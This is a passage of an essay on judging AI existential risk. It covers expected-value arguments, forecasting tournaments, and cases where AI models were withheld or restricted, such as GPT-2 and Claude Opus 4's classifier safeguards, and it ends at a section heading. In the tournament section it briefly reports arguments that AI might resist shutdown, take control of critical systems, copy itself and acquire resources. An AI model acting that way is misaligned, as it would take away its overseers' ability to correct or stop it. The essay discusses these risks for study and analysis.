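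The second project comes out worse, even though it initially looked 50 times better. Karnofsky used this argument in 2011, when he was running GiveWell, to explain why donors should not take large expected-value estimates literally. In 2016, he led Open Philanthropy into work on AI risk.

He may have been consistent. A bell curve with a spread of 10 makes it practically impossible for any project to save 1,000 lives per million dollars, but some projects are hundreds of times better than others. If true values commonly differ by factors of ten, and the rough estimate may also be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate should be revised on a logarithmic scale. The best guess is then 100 lives, which is ten times 10 and a tenth of 1,000. The speculative project loses nine tenths of its apparent value and still comes out well ahead.

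The curse is therefore a good reason to lower the figures in any argument for AI work, but it can't show that the work is a poor choice. Donors can also reduce the noise in their estimates by paying for better evidence, such as trials in global health, but nobody can observe how much a safety grant reduced the chance of extinction.

### The dismal theorem

The climate economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem in 2009, which he called the dismal theorem. An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of $10 trillion has 1 in 100, a loss of $100 trillion has 1 in 1,000, and so on without end. Every possibility adds $0.1 trillion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would settle at about $0.11 trillion.

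In Weitzman's model, limited climate data leave a "fat" tail, in which the probability of warming falls slowly as the warming becomes more extreme. The harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything now to insure against the worst case, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops giving useful answers.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but replied that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the model assumes that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That second assumption implies that people would give up anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, and they don't. Governments can also learn and change course while the climate warms. This is less reassuring for AI, because nobody could correct a policy after extinction.

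Weitzman recognised that putting a limit on the loss makes the answer finite. Extinction has a natural limit if one counts only people now alive. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. Weitzman worried that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen, and economic models of AI have a similar weakness.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a one-off risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. The answer depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. They assume throughout that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

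| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, in line with many studies of how individuals behave. They warn that these studies may reveal little about how much risk humanity should take with its own existence. Someone could accept all their facts about AI and still reach the opposite decision by choosing another plausible value. Their conclusion that safety research deserves more money depends less on this choice. Even at a risk aversion of 1, their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove two successive extinction risks of 1% each.

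### Accepting tiny chances or ignoring them

The expected value of reducing extinction risk is much larger if it includes people who may live in the distant future. In 2013 Nick Bostrom suggested that the Earth could support at least 10 quadrillion more lives. Cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. With numbers this large, almost any argument that an action would help prevent extinction can justify choosing it over a certain benefit to people alive today.

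Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a guaranteed modest benefit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard this view is to avoid. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting any extra life.

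Each trade looked sensible, but together they lead to a terrible result. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory must accept one of three unwelcome options. It can endorse the whole series, which is reckless. It can refuse some trade that offers a vastly better prize for a tiny extra risk, which is timid. Or it can hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

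Bradley Monton recommends ignoring very small probabilities and sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon would have ignored anything below 1 in 10,000. The donor's 1 in 100 million chance falls between these thresholds, so Buffon would reject the donation and Monton would consider it. Applying a threshold also leads to different decisions depending on how people group their choices. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 1 million, 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a disaster will all do nothing, although together they have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

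Hayden Wilkinson argues that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it. People who reject it have to set an arbitrary cutoff, so that a negligible change in probability outweighs any difference in the payoff. He also shows that their choices may have to depend on how well life went in distant times and places that they can't affect, such as an ancient civilisation.

Nobody has solved this problem, but most decisions about AI don't require a solution. A government facing a 1% risk isn't dealing with a tiny probability, and the donor's gift can do about as much good as a gift to a malaria charity, even counting only people now alive. The problem becomes serious when someone defends a project with almost no chance of success by pointing to trillions of unborn people.

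### When more danger makes safety work worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about the long run undermines the appeal to future generations. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. If r never changes, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. If a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If each century is worth v, survival is worth v / r, counting this century and the expected ones after it. The project's expected gain is therefore f × r × v / r, or f × v.

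Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. A reduction of one percentage point is worth a century if the risk is 1% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Saving humanity from AI is worth less if something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards. Even permanently reducing the risk from 20% to 18% in every century would add only a little over half a century.

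The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 1,000 more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries. Supporters of AI safety work have a reason to expect such a fall in risk, because a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad finds the evidence for this weak. The risk would have to fall by a large factor, fairly soon, and stay low for a very long time. Believing this requires confidence about centuries nobody can foresee.

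Thorstad has shown that it is hard to be both very pessimistic about every century and certain that safety work has astronomical value. His argument does not affect Gowers's arithmetic, because the eight million people in it are already alive, and most of them would benefit from surviving this century even if humanity ended in the next.

### How people divide a budget among disasters

When a donor divides money among existential risks, the best amount to spend on each also depends on the others, because humanity has to survive them all. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best division and tested whether people could find it. If the risks are independent and spending vᵢ on risk i raises the probability of surviving it from sᵢ to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ, the best division maximizes the product of these raised probabilities.

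Money should go first to the risk with the lowest sᵢ / aᵢ, the present chance of survival divided by how much a given sum would improve it. As spending raises that ratio, it may reach the ratios of other risks, which then begin to deserve a share. In one of the paper's examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Suppose the full budget would raise the first to 9% or the second to 80%.

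| How the budget is spent | First danger | Second danger | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| All on the second | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| All on the first | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| 60% on the first, 40% on the second | 7% | 56% | 3.9% |

Adding 5 percentage points to the chance of surviving the first danger more than doubles that chance. This raises the chance of surviving both dangers by more than spending everything on the second would, even though that spending would add 40 points to the chance of surviving the second.

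In two experiments, Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three disasters. They analysed the answers of 2,072 people. Participants sensibly gave more to disasters that money could do more to prevent, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when the researchers described the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster, or told them how many times the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. In the group told the multipliers, 59% failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other groups.

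The participants were members of the public working on abstract problems, and the experiments assumed that the millionth dollar did as much good as the first. Professional grantmakers might do better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, so they don't have to compare individual projects.

The mistake matters most to people with a very high p(doom). If someone gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 97% chance of surviving pandemics, raising either chance by one percentage point is worth almost the same. If they instead put the chance of surviving AI at 10%, a point gained there is worth nearly ten times as much as a point gained on pandemics. A donor with the second view who splits money evenly between the two is making the error that Elga and colleagues found, unless the pandemic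 money gains far more points.

The early donors do well on the first test when it comes to the arrival of powerful AI, but nobody can yet say whether they judged the danger correctly. Their spending probably passes the second test because it was small compared with the possible loss, although the OpenAI grant may have done harm. They pass the third because Karnofsky and his colleagues moved from scepticism to large grants as their evidence changed, but they have not yet had to show that they would return to scepticism if the evidence weakened.

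## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Expected-value arguments about AI need a probability of catastrophe, and donors and governments have often taken that probability from individual writers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, tried to get better figures. From June to October, it had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, forecast the dangers facing humanity. It offered them money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

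Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that everyone would reach good predictions. The two groups were still far apart when the tournament ended, most of all on AI.

### How the tournament worked

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards people once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that show who is right about the long run. Also, no one would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

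The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who best predicted the others' answers got the highest scores. The method assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so the best way to guess other careful people's answers is to work out the truth. It fails if people can guess their colleagues' opinions without thinking the question through.

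Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

### What the two groups predicted

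The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for disasters caused by AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
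| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The experts' 3% is the median answer of only 29 people. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, so an AI catastrophe was a low-probability event for some of them and not for others. The figures exclude a future in which AI permanently takes control but lets people live, which many people would include in their p(doom).

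In the teams' written arguments, forecasters with low estimates said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humanity would defend itself. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems. Forecasters with high estimates replied that AI would get control of such systems because it was more efficient, that it might resist being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

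Even 0.38% is a large risk by the standards of public safety, because it means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The participants seem to have recognised this. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined a world that spent nothing on any of these risks and had $50 billion to allocate.

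The eightfold gap matters more for expensive measures. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost Americans $10 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. If each of 340 million lives is worth $10 million, the restriction is worth its cost when the risk is above about 0.6%. It would be justified at the median expert's estimate but not at the median superforecaster's.

### Why they did not converge

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. If the gap between experts and superforecasters had arisen only because one group knew facts the other lacked, it should have narrowed as they shared them. The forecasters who were most and least worried about AI also gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions.

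Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed soon by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone can consistently expect a fairly ordinary decade followed by a dangerous one. The second is stronger evidence, because these participants were wrong about how widely others shared their view.

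The people who were best at predicting others' answers, a skill the tournament measured with reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. But that group included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together for years. They predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did. High scores may therefore reflect familiarity with a small community more than insight into AI.

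The working conditions didn't help participants persuade each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants recalled hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part may also have been more worried than those who didn't, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

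In 2023 the institute tried a more focused method, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

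Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the groups' gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If an event E has probability P(E), a consistent forecaster's probability of catastrophe after seeing E can be at most

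P(catastrophe) / P(E).

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can therefore rise to at most 1.2% after seeing something she thought 10% likely. To reach 20%, she would have to see something she thought no more than 0.6% likely. Sceptics with very low estimates can be persuaded only by events they consider nearly impossible, or by finding a mistake in their earlier reasoning.

The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, counting a great fall in population or widespread misery as well as extinction. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. The sceptics expected drastic change to be slow and gave great weight to how rarely anything so extreme has happened. The concerned participants gave more weight to the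 argument that people would struggle to control systems more capable than themselves. These general views of how the world changes affect far more than opinions about AI, and a few years of news are unlikely to overturn them.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed educated members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. It then gave other people examples of very unlikely events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

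Few of these people can have had a settled opinion. The second answer is too low to be a plausible correction of the first, since the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000. People asked for a percentage probably think of numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" suggests rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. The survey changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

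Nobody has shown how much the same effect distorted the tournament's results. A member of the institute's staff replied in the comments that both groups should be less susceptible, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If a different format had cut the experts' median by a factor of ten, it would have fallen from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' published figure.

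### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and a fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

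| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. On that question alone, someone who had thought the two groups equally reliable on AI progress should now favour the experts by 79 to 21. The four outcomes together count as little more than one piece of evidence, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65, would wrongly treat them as independent.

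Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and superforecasters' was 32 times. AI experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were more accurate, but their success may be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

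Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule would have missed every AI advance in the table, but it did well overall because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

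The institute also hoped to learn whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. So neither people alarmed about extinction nor people calm about it can cite the tournament to show that the best forecasters agree with them. This does not show that the two views are equally sound, since accuracy on questions such as the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgement about superhuman machines.

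### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think governments should disregard its extinction estimates. They argue that when a state restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a probability can provide that justification only if there is good reason to believe it.

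Narayanan and Kapoor find no good reason to rely on estimates of the risk of AI extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but no comparable theory describes technology and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the tournament's participants produced estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the participants' written reasons as the same speculation that anyone might offer.

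A good track record could still justify trusting someone's judgement, so they try to show that no record could reveal skill at this task. They imagine a forecaster F who always states the true probability and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of questions. On those, G's average loss on the logarithmic score is also of the order of 0.01, so over all questions F's advantage is of the order of

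0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Luck alone makes an average score over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). For luck to be much smaller than F's advantage, N must be on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million. With the Brier score, N must be on the order of a trillion. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions would give F a 95% chance of scoring higher. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could assemble that many questions about storms, coups and epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder problem. In their example, a brilliant record of predicting elections is no reason to trust someone's forecast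 of whether aliens will land next year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty within the AI safety community. Logarithmic scoring also encourages forecasters to avoid very low numbers, because the penalty is unlimited if they give an event zero probability and it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons to expect underestimates too, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof is on the people who want restrictions.

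A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and the reader answered that such policies should also work if the danger is high.

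Governments can't avoid the question by refusing to put a number on the risk, either. If American lives are valued as before, a $10 billion programme that cut the extinction risk by a tenth would be worth its cost if the risk were above about 1 in 34,000. An official who turns it down must think that the risk is lower, that the programme wouldn't work, or that the money could do more good elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they mainly oppose restrictions on development, where mistakes are far more expensive. Their argument is a good reason not to base a $10 trillion policy on the difference between 0.38% and 3%, but it gives little reason to neglect cheap precautions.

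Another reader found it unclear how a p(doom) accounts for efforts to prevent the disaster. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, but AI risk has no similar baseline without prevention, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Some tournament teams defended low estimates partly by predicting that safety research would grow and that regulation would work. If a policymaker took the 0.38% estimate as proof that regulation was unnecessary and decided not to regulate, one of the reasons for the low estimate would no longer hold.

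Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who used the numbers anyway to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because superforecasters had outperformed domain experts in past research. The tournament's results have since weakened that advice, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

### What forecasters got wrong by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor do think forecasts of AI's abilities can be useful, because people can check them. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

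Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, acknowledges his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that just that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within the year. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they have also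 underestimated AI progress.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey about benchmark scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Among the other benchmarks, forecasters clearly underestimated only the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Todd also chose the questions in his review after seeing many of the results. But the misses he found are large and nearly all in the same direction, which is harder to excuse than a few scattered errors.

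Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a regular panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If so, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's importance by 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

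At the end of the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The later forecast of an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047, implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The two forecasts used different definitions and different people, but this is still a very large revision. It may also be too small, because progress was already close to what superforecasters on the 2026 panel expected by the end of the year. They expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, and before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured a model at just over three hours. Some forecasters now expect much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

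### A survey of nearer catastrophes

Another study from June 2026 reports much higher probabilities, but for a different sort of AI disaster. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The experts considered 24 risks over five years and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, they put all 24 above 5%.

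A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to society on a comparable scale. These thresholds are far below extinction, and the Fukushima accident cost enough to meet the financial one. They are also far from equal. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be

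1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

The risks overlap, so the total they imply is lower than their sum, but perhaps few of the experts considered the total. The format of the question could also have raised their answers. They divided their probability among five levels of harm, so someone who had no idea and split it evenly would have given 20% to the worst.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures are expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The study is more useful for ranking the risks, as reactor risk assessments were for ranking faults. Its estimates are also easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because people can count how many such catastrophes occurred by the end of 2030.

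Its introduction shows how easily such numbers lose their context. It reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but doesn't mention that this was the experts' median, or that the median among the larger group of superforecasters was 0.38%.

### Capabilities and catastrophe

People who expected rapid progress in AI have been right so far, and many of them also expect a disaster. Their success on the first question is only partial evidence on the second. For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, and that system then has to kill everyone despite attempts to prevent it. So, roughly,

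P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction if there is powerful AI).

A benchmark score is evidence about the first factor. The tournament's closing survey asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, which roughly separates the two factors.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 to 1 |
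| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 to 1 |

The first row is lower than the tournament's main results because it covers only the people who answered the closing survey. Just over 20 AI experts answered it, and the second question did not specify the cause of extinction. Still, when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive, their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled. This removed only a small part of their disagreement with the experts, which was mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived.

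The superforecasters underestimated AI progress and clearly put too little probability on early AGI, which is a good reason to raise their 0.38% estimate, perhaps to around 1%. It is a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' view of the danger. Forecasters can also misjudge what AI can do and still be right about its effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. On the 2026 panel, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts, even though superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance more than experts had.

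Faster progress could still increase the second factor by leaving less time for the safety research and regulation that several of the low estimates relied on. But the most direct evidence on that factor comes from how powerful systems behave when people test and use them, and mathematics scores can't measure that behavior.

On the first test, both groups misjudged the speed of AI progress, superforecasters by more, and nobody can yet say which group judged the danger better. The tournament passes the second test because it cost little and showed how fragile the numbers are. Its participants mostly failed the third test in 2022, when they hardly changed their views in response to arguments, but superforecasters have since substantially revised their view of AI progress, though they did so late.

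## AI models withheld or restricted as too dangerous

A company with a finished AI model has to decide whether to release it, even if forecasters' disagreements about AI remain unresolved. Since 2019, developers have several times withheld a model or restricted its use because of harm it might do. They first feared fake news and spam, and later epidemics and attacks on computer networks.

### GPT-2

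On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse.

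OpenAI immediately published a version with far fewer parameters (the values adjusted during training), then three larger versions over the next nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
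| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the largest version. It did not publicly say how much misuse would be too much.

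In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A research centre on terrorism had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extreme ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to use alone. If 1 text in 100 were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 texts it would flag 95 written by machines and 495 written by people. About five in six of the flagged texts would be human-written.

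Many researchers had objected from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In posts collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl noted there that secrecy made the model seem more impressive and prevented anyone from replicating it. By contrast, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to consider how people might misuse their work.

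The lack of reported misuse up to November is weak evidence about the largest version, since few outsiders could use it. But three smaller versions were public, and other groups had released larger language models since August. If such models had been very useful to propagandists, some sign of this should have appeared. The fear was therefore probably exaggerated for GPT-2, though not for later models.

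The delay did fairly little harm, mostly to researchers who wanted to study the full model. It also had little benefit, because OpenAI could not stop others from building something similar. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release, but gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model itself leaked 12 days later.

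### Safeguards against help with biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public but added stricter safeguards. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model that the company had not yet determined was far enough below that level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the second condition applied to Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

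By itself, "we can't rule it out" justifies almost anything. The US health secretary reasoned similarly in 1976 when he treated an unknown chance of a flu pandemic as enough reason to vaccinate everyone. Anthropic's reasoning is more careful because it requires evidence that a model is near the threshold. The company released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but without the new safeguards, after the model showed only modest improvement on the relevant tests.

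Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks chosen to stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to people who had used Claude without safeguards than to people who had only the internet.

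Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, and the company suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. The trial had too few participants, and its tasks were too basic, to support either conclusion. Anthropic placed the subject "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

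The main safeguard for Opus 4 was a second set of AI models that read questions and answers and blocked a narrow range of biological information. They sometimes blocked legitimate questions too, which Anthropic called inevitable, and they required a "moderate" amount of extra computation. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also added protections against theft of the model and said it might remove the new measures if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. These measures restricted most users far less than withholding the model would have, although biologists were most likely to have legitimate questions blocked.

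### Forecasts of epidemics and a trial in the laboratory

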